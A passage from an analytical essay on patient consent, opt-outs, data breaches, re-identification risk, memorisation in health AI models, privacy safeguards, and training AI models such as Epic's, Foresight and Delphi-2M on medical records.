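The third controversy is about Palantir, an American data-analysis company. In 2023 NHS England gave it a contract worth £330 million for a Federated Data Platform, software that connects data held by hospitals and local health boards to help them plan and run services. Ali (2026), a trainee GP, sets out the objections in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*. Palantir also works for armies and intelligence agencies, and has used an app that draws on health data to help the US immigration agency find people to detain. American law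 can oblige the company to hand over data even if it is stored in Britain.

Frith told MPs in a letter dated 21 August 2026 that about 20,000 people had opted out when the platform was announced in 2023, and about 60,000 more in the four months before the letter. He attributed the rise to increased media interest, and said separately that he was concerned about mistrust of Palantir and its possible effect on people's willingness to share data. Stanciuc (2026) covered the letter under the headline *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, which is a little stronger than what Frith wrote. The two explanations largely overlap if Palantir was the reason for the media interest, but the figures alone cannot show why anyone opted out.

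The 60,000 are about 0.1% of the population, a small number compared with the total after 2021. In the kidney example, if opt-outs were on the scale of 2021, with 5% of patients opting out in general but 20% of injured takers, the drug would still appear to raise the risk by about 70%, instead of doubling it. More than half of the injured takers would have to opt out to hide the harm completely. A low opt-out rate therefore gives good protection against consent bias in studies of the whole population, but less in studies of a small group with a particular reason for mistrust. If many recent immigrants opted out because they feared deportation, research on their health could suffer badly even though the national rate hardly changed.

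Parliament is considering a Health Bill that would create a single patient record for each person in England, combining GP, hospital, mental health and social care records. The government proposed the bill in May 2026 and was still trying to pass it on 1 December, when PoliticsHome published *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026). The record is meant for patients and the people treating them, and Ali accepts that it could be invaluable in an emergency department at midnight. But Ali worries that the bill would shift control from GP practices, which are now the legal controllers of their patients' records, to politicians.

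Ali also reports that existing promises may have been broken. NHS England said GP data would enter local versions of the Palantir platform only if practices agreed. According to the charity Medact, analysts at some local health boards say their employers have told them to load GP data without explicit agreement, relying on vague wording in older contracts. If true, this is the kind of discovery that made people opt out in 2021.

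### What patients keep from their doctors

A patient who opts out removes her record from some research, but if she instead hides her drinking from her GP, the record becomes wrong for both research and her own treatment, and nobody can see that anything is missing. Ploug cites three surveys, published between 2014 and 2017, in which 12 to 15% of patients said they had withheld information from health staff because of privacy worries. Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention a similar figure, one in six, but it also includes people who avoided care or paid privately.

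Withholding on this scale is a minor problem for research. Suppose a fifth of people drink heavily, which raises their risk of liver disease from 1% to 4%. If 13% of the heavy drinkers deny it and researchers count them as moderate, heavy drinkers' risk will appear to be 3.7 times that of moderate drinkers instead of four times. If 30% deny it, the figure falls to 3.3. Withholding can do more harm to the patient, because a doctor who doesn't know how much she drinks may prescribe something dangerous.

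These surveys do not show that using records without consent makes patients withhold information. They asked about privacy in general, and a patient may hide something because she fears hackers, her employer or the receptionist. To support Ploug's prediction, researchers would need to show that patients become less frank when a health service stops asking them about research, for instance by comparing a region before and after the change. He has some indirect evidence from an American survey about a national biobank, in which 75% of people agreed that they would have more trust if researchers asked for consent to every use of their samples. But people tend to say yes when a survey offers them more control, and those who trust researchers more may not tell their doctors more.

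What people do about their records often differs from what they say. In the surveys Ploug cites, 68 to 82% of people were concerned about the privacy or security of their records or of health data exchange, and in another survey 66% had privacy concerns about sharing health information for research. Far fewer refuse when they have a real decision to make:

| Decision | Rule | Refused |
|---|---|---|
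| Research on newborns' blood spots, Texas, 2009 | Opt-out | 2.9% |
| Research on hospital records, Minnesota, late 1990s | Opt-out | 3.2% |
| Research on records, American community practice, late 1990s | Opt-in, asked at registration | 3.6% |
| Linking babies' records, South Australia, 2009 | Opt-out | 4.4% |
| Use of records for research and planning, England, after 2021 | Opt-out | Over 5% |
| General consent to research, Geneva, 2019–2020 patients | Opt-in, asked by post | 6.2% |

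Ignorance explains part of the gap. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a review in which 11 of 13 studies found that the public had little understanding of how medical data are used, and people can't object to a use they haven't heard of. But the American practice gave its patients a form, and only 3.6% refused, with another 4.5% undecided. Many people seem to be both worried and willing. The Geneva figure could also understate opposition. Among patients who answered the hospital's letter, 21% said no, and some of those who didn't answer may have felt the same.

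The table suggests that most patients who stay in under opt-out would not have refused, which gives opt-out some support. It does not support removing the choice altogether. Letting 3 to 6% of patients leave does very little harm to most studies, and those patients are probably the most likely to stop confiding in their doctors if they can't leave.

### Opt-outs in other countries

Australia's My Health Record, a national online summary of each person's care, began as an opt-in scheme in 2012 and enrolled about a quarter of the population in six years. The government then switched to opt-out. By the deadline at the end of January 2019, about 2.5 million people, or one in ten, had opted out. This was a much higher rate than in any of the research projects in the table, perhaps because the decision covered the record itself as well as its use in research, and because it followed months of argument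 in the press. The switch gave nearly everyone else a record but did not make doctors upload anything to it, and about half of the records were still empty a year later.

Dutch rules require consent by default, but De Man and colleagues explain that the country's code of conduct lets researchers go without it if asking would produce a low or selective response that they could not correct for. The research must also be in the public interest, and patients must still be able to object. This rule is better than a general waiver because researchers must show that asking would spoil their particular study. A cancer register would pass that test, but a study comparing two drugs might not.

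The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, will make opt-out the norm for secondary use across the Union. Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make it available, through national access bodies, for purposes such as research, public health and training algorithms. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse that decision. Opting out does not affect projects that already have a permit. Member states may also pass laws that let public bodies use opted-out patients' data for important public purposes if the bodies cannot get the data another way. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genetic data, from March 2031.

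An opt-out protects a patient only if she can find it and it does what she thinks it does. England has a poor record on the second condition. The NHS website offers a choice about research and planning, but explains on a separate page when that choice does not apply. A woman who sets this national opt-out and thinks she has fully opted out would normally still be in the OpenSAFELY study of the kidney drug, because OpenSAFELY honours only a different one, the type 1 opt-out. Language is another barrier. In Geneva the consent form came in eleven languages, and 29% of French speakers signed it, compared with 15% of people whose language was not among the eleven. People who cannot read a consent form will not be able to read instructions for opting out either, and under an opt-out system their silence counts as consent.

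In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential complains that institutions work around patients' choices instead of respecting them. Its example is Foresight, an AI model trained on NHS records. The group wants the NHS App to show patients a list of every project that uses their data, which would help with both patients' ignorance and their mistrust. If 3% of patients object after seeing such a list, a health service can reasonably conclude that the other 97% accept how it uses their data. The health service in England could not have concluded this from care.data, because most households had not received the leaflet about it.

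## How likely the privacy harms are and how far they can be reduced

Porsdam Mann and colleagues based their claim of minimal risk partly on a 0.02% yearly chance of a breach at a US healthcare provider, compared with 0.7% for a road injury. By recent figures, a breach is more likely than a road injury, although most of the leaked records came from billing, not research.

### Rebuilding the 0.02% estimate

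Porsdam Mann and colleagues used the US health department's public list of breaches that affect 500 or more people. They counted 6.9 million records breached between the end of 2009 and April 2016. They excluded business associates (companies that handle data for hospitals and insurers) because three of them accounted for 6.4 million of the records and did no research. Healthcare providers accounted for 68,735 records a year, in a population of 318.9 million.

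The count looks far too low. A breach at the insurer Anthem in 2015 affected almost 79 million people, more than eleven times the count for the whole period. The count probably includes only breaches listed under "electronic medical record". In 2024, breaches in that category affected 184,532 people, while breaches of network servers, which can hold the same information, affected 238 million.

These 2024 figures come from the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. The largest breach that year was a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes insurance claims. It affected 192.7 million people by the company's final count, according to PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*. Paubox's *OCR reports 242 million records exposed in 2024* gives a total of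 113 million for 2023, and OPEN MINDS's *6,468 Personal Health Information Data Breaches Reported To Feds* gives 732 million records over fifteen years.

| What the figure covers | People or records a year | Per 100 US residents |
|---|---|---|
| Providers, 2016 estimate | 68,735 | 0.02 |
| Road injuries, 2009 | over 2 million | 0.7 |
| Providers, 2024 | 34.5 million | 10 |
| Business associates, 2024 | 206.9 million | 61 |
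| All large breaches, 2024 | 242.9 million | 71 |
| The same without Change Healthcare | 50.9 million | 15 |
| All large breaches, 2023 | 113 million | 34 |
| Average, October 2009 to October 2024 | 48.8 million | 15 |

The last column counts a person twice if their data leaked twice, so it is not quite a probability. The yearly rate also varies widely. Maryland Health Care Commission's *Health Care Data Breaches* (2025) attributes more than half of all breached records to Anthem, Change Healthcare and a group of attacks on outside suppliers in 2023. But even the 2024 rate for providers alone is about 470 times the 2016 estimate and 14 times the rate of road injury.

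A breach usually does less harm than a car crash, and many people never notice that their data leaked. The risk from provider breaches in 2024 would equal the risk on the road if about one affected person in fourteen suffered harm as bad as a typical road injury. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that the real proportion is unknown. The chance of serious harm must also vary a great deal between patients, since the statistics count someone whose billing address leaked the same as someone whose psychiatric history leaked.

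The causes of data breaches have changed. In 2016 Porsdam Mann and colleagues described stolen, unencrypted computers as a common cause. In 2024 breaches caused by theft affected 54,500 people, while hacking affected 241.6 million.

None of this measures the risk that research adds. The official report groups breaches by provider, health plan, claims clearinghouse and business associate, with no category for research. Porsdam Mann and colleagues left out business associates partly because those records would have leaked whether or not anyone used them for research. That reason is fair, but it also applies to records stolen from a hacked clinic, and excluding clinics too would leave no data for an estimate.

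Using daily life as the standard also makes research easier to justify as hacking becomes more common, which should not happen. A study that gave each patient a 1% chance of a breach would look reckless compared with a background rate of 0.02% and trivial compared with one of 71%.

### Exposures at UK Biobank

Better evidence about research comes from UK Biobank, a study of 500,000 British volunteers who agreed to let scientists around the world use their data, including their hospital records. From 2012, approved researchers could download de-identified data to their own computers under a contract that required them to keep it secure and delete it afterwards.

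Some researchers have accidentally published UK Biobank participants' data along with their analysis code, which journals often require them to post on public websites such as GitHub. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that the *Guardian* found dozens of such exposures in March 2026. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants, at least 80% of the volunteers. It did not include their names.

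A month later an anonymous tip-off led UK Biobank to three advertisements for participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace. UK Biobank's monitoring had missed all three, one of which offered records on all 500,000 participants. According to UK Biobank (2026), in two of the three cases the institutions said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but it relies heavily on what the institutions told it and cannot verify this independently.

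Porsdam Mann and colleagues had thought researchers unlikely to be victims or perpetrators of theft. In this case, researchers already had the data, so nobody needed to hack a system to get it. UK Biobank stopped most downloads in 2024, but it had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before then, and about 700 of them have not confirmed that they deleted it. By 22 May 2026, 158 participants had withdrawn over the advertisements.

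UK Biobank knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation. But Briefly's *Confidential health records from UK BioBank project exposed online* describes how the *Guardian*, with one volunteer's consent, found what appeared to be that person's hospital diagnoses using only their month and year of birth and details of one major operation. The volunteers' birth dates span about 400 months, so roughly 1,000 people in a file of 400,000 were born in any given month. If one in 1,000 of them had that operation, only about one person matches both details.

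### How a record without a name becomes identifiable

Re-identifying a patient usually requires two sources. Suppose a hospital file has no names but gives each patient's date of birth, sex and ZIP code, and an electoral roll gives the same facts along with names. If a hospital record matches only one person on the roll, that person is probably the patient.

How often this works depends on how many people share the same facts. Take a postcode area with 10,000 residents. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,400 combinations. If the residents were spread evenly over these, the chance that a woman shares hers with nobody else would be

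(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 0.84

so about 84% of residents would be unique. If the hospital gave only the year of birth and the first three digits of the postcode, as the Safe Harbor rule in US law requires, there would be 160 combinations. In an area of 500,000 people, about 3,100 would then share each one. But the file also contains medical facts. An operation that one in 1,000 of these people had would reduce the 3,100 to about three, and one more unusual fact would often leave a single person.

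The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used the method in the 1990s to identify the hospital records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. A state agency had released employees' hospital data without names, and Sweeney compared it with the electoral roll for Cambridge, where Weld lived. Six people on the roll shared Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in the right postcode area. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and postcode could single out 87% of Americans.

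Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, objected in 2012 that many adults in Cambridge were missing from the voter roll, so one of them might have shared Weld's details. Weld's hospital visit had also been in the news, which made the match much easier to confirm. The first objection applies to most research files, because they cover only part of the population, and a record that is unique in the file may also fit people outside it. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye answered it in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019) with a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct even when the file is incomplete. They calculated that fifteen demographic facts would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Few medical files include that many demographic facts, but a long medical history can serve the same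 purpose.

Earlier methods of re-identifying people needed data in structured columns, which gave doctors' notes some protection. Language models have weakened that protection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used them to identify pseudonymous users of the discussion site Hacker News from ordinary text, with few false matches and results that would take a human investigator hours to achieve. They did not test health records, and a patient's medical notes may have less in common with her online writing than two of her online profiles have with each other.

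*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that a language model found patients' identifying details that de-identification software had missed. These details were also unmarked in the reference copies that developers use to grade such software, so the software's published accuracy may be too high. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses language models to simulate an attack on a case summary before a hospital releases it. The simulated attacker draws up a shortlist that contains the right patient with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital can delete more details or withhold the summary. Ontario's privacy regulator uses a comparable limit, a re-identification risk of 0.09, or about one chance in eleven.

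There is still no reliable rate for real medical files. UK Biobank's oversight committee, which reviewed the subject after the advertisements, found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" and recommended new research that accounts for the latest AI models.

### What a trained model retains

A model trained on patient records may disclose them even if the records never leak. Many such models work like chatbots, but predict the next diagnosis, prescription or test in a patient's history instead of the next word. Someone who knows the beginning of a patient's history could ask the model to continue it. If the model has memorised details of that patient's record, the continuation may reveal them.

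A model that accurately continues a patient's record has not necessarily memorised it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tuberculosis. A good model should suggest it for a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient's record in the training data mentioned it.

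To tell whether a model is drawing on memory or medical knowledge, researchers compare patients whose records it learned from with similar patients whose records it never saw. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, did this with a model trained on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, a dataset of American hospital records. In one test, they took patients with depression, gave the model just enough of each history to make it unique, and counted how often the model's continuation included the diagnosis. In another, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of every history and trained a second model on the altered records. Medical knowledge cannot help a model guess the label, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from memory.

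| Test | Patients in the training data | Patients left out |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that revealed depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Telling an A patient from a B patient | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| The same, after overtraining on only 1,000 patients | 100% | 50.0% |

The large model retained a little about its patients as a group, but the tests could not reliably extract any one patient's information. The last row shows that the label test works, and that a model can memorise every patient when it is trained on only a few for too long. The depression test is weaker evidence because the diagnosis often came so late in a record that the model stopped before reaching it. Even the large model was small, with about 50 million adjustable parameters.

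Tonekaboni and colleagues tested a different model on the same hospital dataset and found that it revealed more about a patient to someone who already knew more about them. It never confidently predicted a sensitive diagnosis from a patient's age alone, but when given the first 50 entries in each record, it predicted a mental health condition for 202 patients and was correct for 72% of them. Much of this could be sound medical inference. For instance, one prediction of HIV followed a blood test that often points to it. A prediction of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old who had suffered falls was harder to explain.

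Researchers tested whether a model's predictions came from memory of individual patients by changing only the age in a patient's record. A prediction that disappears when the patient is made a year older probably came from memory of one person. In the two cases they describe in detail, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests that it had learned a general pattern.

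The tests included extra checks on patients with a diagnosis that appears only once in the training data and on patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the dataset. Both groups are easier to identify if data leaks. The tests did not show that the model had memorized their data more than other patients' data.

Models trained on doctors' notes have done much worse at protecting privacy. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained language models to diagnose disease using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals. The models reproduced 3,192 pieces of legally protected information, such as names or dates. When the researchers read 200 of the outputs, they found another 98 sensitive details that the legal definition does not cover, including diagnoses and family relationships. Larger models memorised more, as did models given a longer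 piece of the original text. Training models on something else afterwards was a poor remedy, since they retained up to 87% of what they had memorised from earlier medical texts.

The Yale models were trained on far fewer patients than the model Stibbe and colleagues tested, and on free text instead of standard codes. Either could explain the difference in results. Deleting repeated passages before training might help, but Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that models also memorise from passages that are only similar. A near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and the usual methods of removing duplicates leave near-copies in place. Doctors often copy notes from one visit to the next with small changes, so patients with long illnesses may be especially exposed.

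medConfidential argues that models trained on NHS records should stay inside the secure environment, and that researchers should take out only findings that someone can read and check. This is sensible for any model that has not passed tests like these. A table of results can be inspected line by line, whereas nobody can read a file of model parameters and see whether a patient is in it.

### Secure environments and federated analysis

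The researchers who exported UK Biobank's data broke its rules, but its online platform, unlike OpenSAFELY, had no check on exports that could have stopped them. UK Biobank closed the platform in April 2026 and notified more than 28,000 researchers, some of whom complained about missed thesis deadlines. Checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank plans to introduce an automated system in early 2027.

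Results lose accuracy because checkers withhold small numbers, which could identify individuals. Suppose they withhold any count below 10. The kidney study's injury counts, about 47 among takers and 23 or 24 among non-takers, could still leave the environment. But if the researchers compared England's nine regions, they could expect about five injuries per region among takers and fewer than three among non-takers, so the checkers would withhold almost all the regional counts.

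In federated analysis, each organisation analyses its own records and shares only the results. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe the FDA's Sentinel system, in which a central office sends a program to organisations that hold data, and each runs it and returns summary counts. Adding up ten hospitals' counts gives the same total as pooling their records, so the kidney study would lose nothing. But if each hospital had a tenth of the patients and withheld counts below 10, the study would usually get no injury counts. Federated analysis can also miss a patient who took the drug at one hospital and was injured at another, unless both hospitals identify her by the same code.

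Hospitals can also train a model this way, by sending one another updates to the model instead of scans. In *Federated learning in medicine* (2020), Micah Sheller and co-authors found that a model trained this way across ten institutions to outline brain tumours reached 99% of the quality of one trained on their pooled scans. But federated training does not prevent memorisation, because the finished model has still learned from every hospital's patients.

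### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are records of imaginary patients, which a model generates to resemble real ones. OpenSAFELY's random dummy data are the simplest kind. Using them does not reduce accuracy, since the results come from real patients' records.

Researchers take a bigger risk when they draw conclusions directly from synthetic records. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that the model they tested produced rare medical codes less often than they occurred in the real data. If a drug doubled the risk of a rare injury, but a generator halved the injury's rate among people taking the drug and kept it accurate for everyone else, the drug would appear harmless. A generator that matched the real data more closely would reduce this error, but one that matched it too closely would start to reproduce real patients' records.

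### Differential privacy

The other safeguards have no fixed measure of how much protection they give. Differential privacy does. It adds random noise to results so that nobody can learn much from them about whether any one person's record was included. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

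In differential privacy, a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including one person's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely, since e^0.1 is 1.105. At ε = 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.

For a simple count, researchers can meet this definition by adding noise whose average size is 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published number is wrong by 10 on average. An error of 10 hardly matters if 20,000 people have the condition, but it is half the total if only 20 do. The table shows what happens to the kidney study if the researchers add noise to the number of injuries in each group and allow for it in their test.

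| Privacy level | Average error in each count | Chance of detecting the harm with 235,000 per group | People per group needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 80% | 235,000 |
| ε = 1 | 1 | 78% | 248,000 |
| ε = 0.1 | 10 | 19% | 690,000 |

Moderate privacy protection has very little effect on this study, but strong protection means it needs almost three times as many patients. This makes it hard to have both strong privacy and fewer records in use. The protection also weakens with each question asked of the data. After 100 counts at ε = 0.1, the total ε guaranteed is only 10, so a result could be up to 22,000 times as likely with the woman's record as without it.

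Developers can also limit memorisation by adding noise while training an AI model. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2021), Vinith Suriyakumar and three co-authors found that this made predictions from hospital records much less accurate, and that large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the predictions. Results were more encouraging in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (2024), in which Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and co-authors trained a model on 193,311 chest X-rays. They found lower accuracy but little added discrimination by age or sex, though there were signs that accuracy fell more for difficult diagnoses and some subgroups.

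### Small groups

For the kidney study, these safeguards nearly remove the conflict between privacy and research. The study needs only a few large counts, which can come from a secure environment with a little noise added. To make up for the noise, it would need about 6% more patients. The woman whose blood test it uses would run almost no extra risk. She might still object to the purpose of a study or to what its findings do to people like her, and adding noise would not address those objections.

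When a disease has only 50 known patients, researchers still cannot get accurate results about them while strongly protecting their privacy. The diagnosis alone almost identifies them, and a model trained only on their records could easily memorise those records. Staff who check results before release would withhold most of those about these patients, synthetic data might leave the patients out, and adding strong noise would make a count of all 50 wrong by 10 on average.

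However, a clinic can write to 50 people, tell them that their records will be easier to trace than most, and let them decide whether the research is worth the risk.

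## Training AI on patient records

A clinic can ask 50 patients for permission to use their records, but asking is much harder when an AI model is trained on the records of millions. Epic, an American company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, trained its newest model on the records of 172 million people. Training also has a broader result than a study of a kidney drug, which produces a finding about that drug. It produces a program that can make predictions about anyone, including predictions nobody had in mind when the doctors wrote the records.

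### Guessing the next event

A patient record is largely a list of dated codes. Developers put a patient's codes in order and turn each into one or more tokens, the units that the model processes. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) explains how Epic does this with 14,704 kinds of token. Low-dose aspirin becomes three tokens, one for each part of its international drug code. A blood test produces one token when staff take the sample and others when the result arrives, so a result never appears in the sequence before the doctor could have seen it. Other tokens stand for births, deaths and gaps in time.

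Suppose a woman's record shows a visit to her doctor, a blood test and a high creatinine result. The model reads this far and gives a probability to every possible next token, such as a repeat test or a new prescription. The training program then compares these guesses with what actually happened:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

During training, a program calculates a loss, which is lower when the model gave the right answer a higher probability. If a patient had a repeat test and the model had given it a 20% chance, the loss is 1.61. At 25%, it would be 1.39. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right answer more likely next time. It does this for every token in every record. Epic chose the size of its newest model by aiming for an average loss of about 1.0, which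 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the right answer.

To predict whether the woman will develop kidney failure, the model simulates possible futures for her. It picks the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated, adds it to her history and repeats the process until it has covered two years. Epic usually runs 60 of these simulations when it predicts disease. If kidney failure appears in six of them, her estimated risk is 10%.

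Running 60 simulations is a coarse way to measure small risks, because the lowest nonzero risk they can show is 1.7%. Each of the six new diseases in an earlier Epic study affected fewer than 1.5% of patients over two years. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) found that running more simulations improved the predictions, particularly for these diseases.

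### The main models

*Foresight* (2022) describes an early model of this kind, built by researchers in London. They used notes from King's College Hospital going back to 1999, notes on patients with serious mental illness at the South London and Maudsley trust, and a public American intensive care dataset. Software first picked the medical concepts out of the doctors' free text. The project had ethics approval, and patients could opt out.

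A later version of Foresight used coded records from almost everyone in England. The data covered 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. Epic's models use Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from health systems that use Epic's software. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from a much smaller group, UK Biobank's volunteers.

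| Model | Whose records | Basis for using them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M | 0.4 million UK Biobank volunteers | Consent | Predicted over 1,000 diseases about as well as existing single-disease models |
| Comet, Epic's first | 118 million patients in Cosmos | De-identified, so US law requires no consent | Generally matched or beat purpose-built models on 78 tasks |
| Curiosity-0826-4B, Epic's newest | 191 million patients in Cosmos, 19 million of them kept back for testing | The same | Predicted hospital readmission better than a purpose-built model |
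| Foresight, national version | 57 million people in England | Data collected for COVID-19 research | Tested on COVID-19 outcomes, but no results have left the secure environment |

Delphi-2M passed a demanding test in which its builders ran it on data from 1.9 million Danes without changing any of its parameters. Comet's results were more mixed than the summary suggests. In patients treated for high cholesterol, Comet did worse than purpose-built models at predicting every diagnosis tested, and Waxler and colleagues could not explain why.

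Other hospitals are now building their own models. *TWICE* (2026) lists one that predicts a patient's next diagnosis from 896 categories, trained on the data of 1.7 million patients at Mass General Brigham, an American health system. Another, trained on more than 200 million records from a single Japanese hospital, simulates a patient's next seven days.

### What more records added

Waxler and colleagues found that larger models trained with more computing power made better predictions. The three Comet models all learned from the same pool of about 136 billion training tokens, so this result does not prove that more patients help. The smallest model processed 90 billion tokens, less than the whole pool. The largest processed 1.7 trillion, so it went through the same records about twelve times. Most of the largest model's advantage must have come from its size and this repetition.

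Epic's next model is a slightly better test, because the number of patients rose by 62%, from 118 to 191 million. The results for adults changed by very different amounts:

| Task | Change from the previous model |
|---|---|
| Ranking patients by risk of readmission within 30 days | Correct for 79.9% of pairs, up from 77.2% |
| Ranking patients by risk of six new diseases | Between 1.7% worse and 1.9% better |
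| Predicting blood test results after a change of treatment | Error 18% to 46% lower |

As with the genetic score for depression, each pair consists of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not. Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly.

If the model followed the average learning curve for image recognition, 62% more data would cut its error by about 4%. Its improvement on blood test results is far too large for the extra data alone to explain. Epic had also changed how it recorded those results. The old model sorted each test's values into ten groups with equal numbers of results, which could put a mildly raised result in the same group as a critical one. The new model uses 30 groups and separates extreme values more finely. Nagarathnam and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed because they made them all at once, but better detail about each patient probably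 helped more than additional patients did.

The earlier models were trained without any children's records. The new model predicts asthma attacks about as well in children as in adults, but it is less accurate for sickle cell crises in children. For these, it correctly ranks 82% to 85% of pairs of children by risk, compared with 92% of pairs of adults.

Delphi-2M works for common diseases, though it was trained only on volunteers, and on less than a four-hundredth as many people as Epic's newest model. This is evidence that useful models don't require everybody's records. Nobody has tested the two models on the same patients, so it is unclear how much performance is lost by using fewer records. Volunteers also differ from other people, and Shmatko and colleagues report that their model learned biases from its data.

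### Better predictions and better health

A model can rank patients by risk well and still be of little use to a doctor. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 patients will develop a disease within two years, and that a model scores a patient who will develop it above one who won't 80% of the time. If a hospital sets the threshold so that the model wrongly flags 5% of the patients who won't develop the disease, it will flag 4,950 of them and, if the risk scores follow bell curves, about 325 of the 1,000 who will. Only about one in 16 flagged patients would develop the disease, and the model would miss about two-thirds of those who did.

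Sometimes a model predicts a diagnosis that the doctor already suspects. For most of the liver, pancreatic and rheumatic diseases in one test, Comet flagged more than a quarter of patients weeks before their diagnosis. But a doctor who suspects hepatitis orders liver tests, and the model may just have learned to associate those orders with the disease. Waxler and colleagues accept that their analysis does not rule this out.

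A good forecast also doesn't show which treatment to choose. Doctors give some drugs mainly to sicker patients, so a model may correctly predict that people who start such a drug will do badly, even if the drug helps them. Nagarathnam and colleagues warn against reading their model's predictions as effects of treatment, and say the model needs trials in working hospitals before routine use.

Breast screening and colonoscopy have the strongest evidence of benefit from AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists its own assessment, according to *AI software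 as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44% less mammogram reading.

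These percentages count a cancer as missed if doctors diagnose it between screenings. Together with the detection rates, they imply that missed cancers fell from about 1.8 to 1.6 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. The software helped find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer surfaced before the next screening. Some of the other extra cancers would have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European experts think the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is a reasonable inference, though a fall in deaths would be better evidence.

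The software, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara 1.7, was trained to recognize cancer using mammograms from earlier patients. The trial would have had the same result whether or not those women had agreed to this use, so it is evidence that such training can be worthwhile, but not that companies may do it without asking.

A model that does well on stored images may need adjusting before a hospital can use it. Google's system found more cancers than the first radiologist did in 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services. Its developers also ran it at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care. The new images differed enough from the stored ones that the developers had to reset the system's threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

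No evidence comparable to the Swedish trial yet supports Foresight or Epic's models. A patient asked to share her record for the sake of better care can fairly reply that better care from these models is still only a hope.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to give Google-owned DeepMind the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients for Streams, DeepMind's kidney injury app. The agreement led to the first big British dispute about an AI company and patient records, although it did not involve training a model. Streams applied a fixed NHS formula to patients' creatinine results.

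The trust defended the transfer as part of patients' own care, for which doctors do not normally ask separate permission. That defence makes sense for a patient whose kidneys are failing, but it is hard to apply to the many others whose records DeepMind received to test an app that might never be used for them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, investigated for a year and decided in July 2017 that the deal had "failed to comply with data protection law", The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data* reported. The ICO required the trust, which was legally responsible for the records, to change its practices but did not fine it.

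Andrew Prismall, a former patient, then sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. The High Court threw out the claim in *Prismall v Google* in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal in December 2024.

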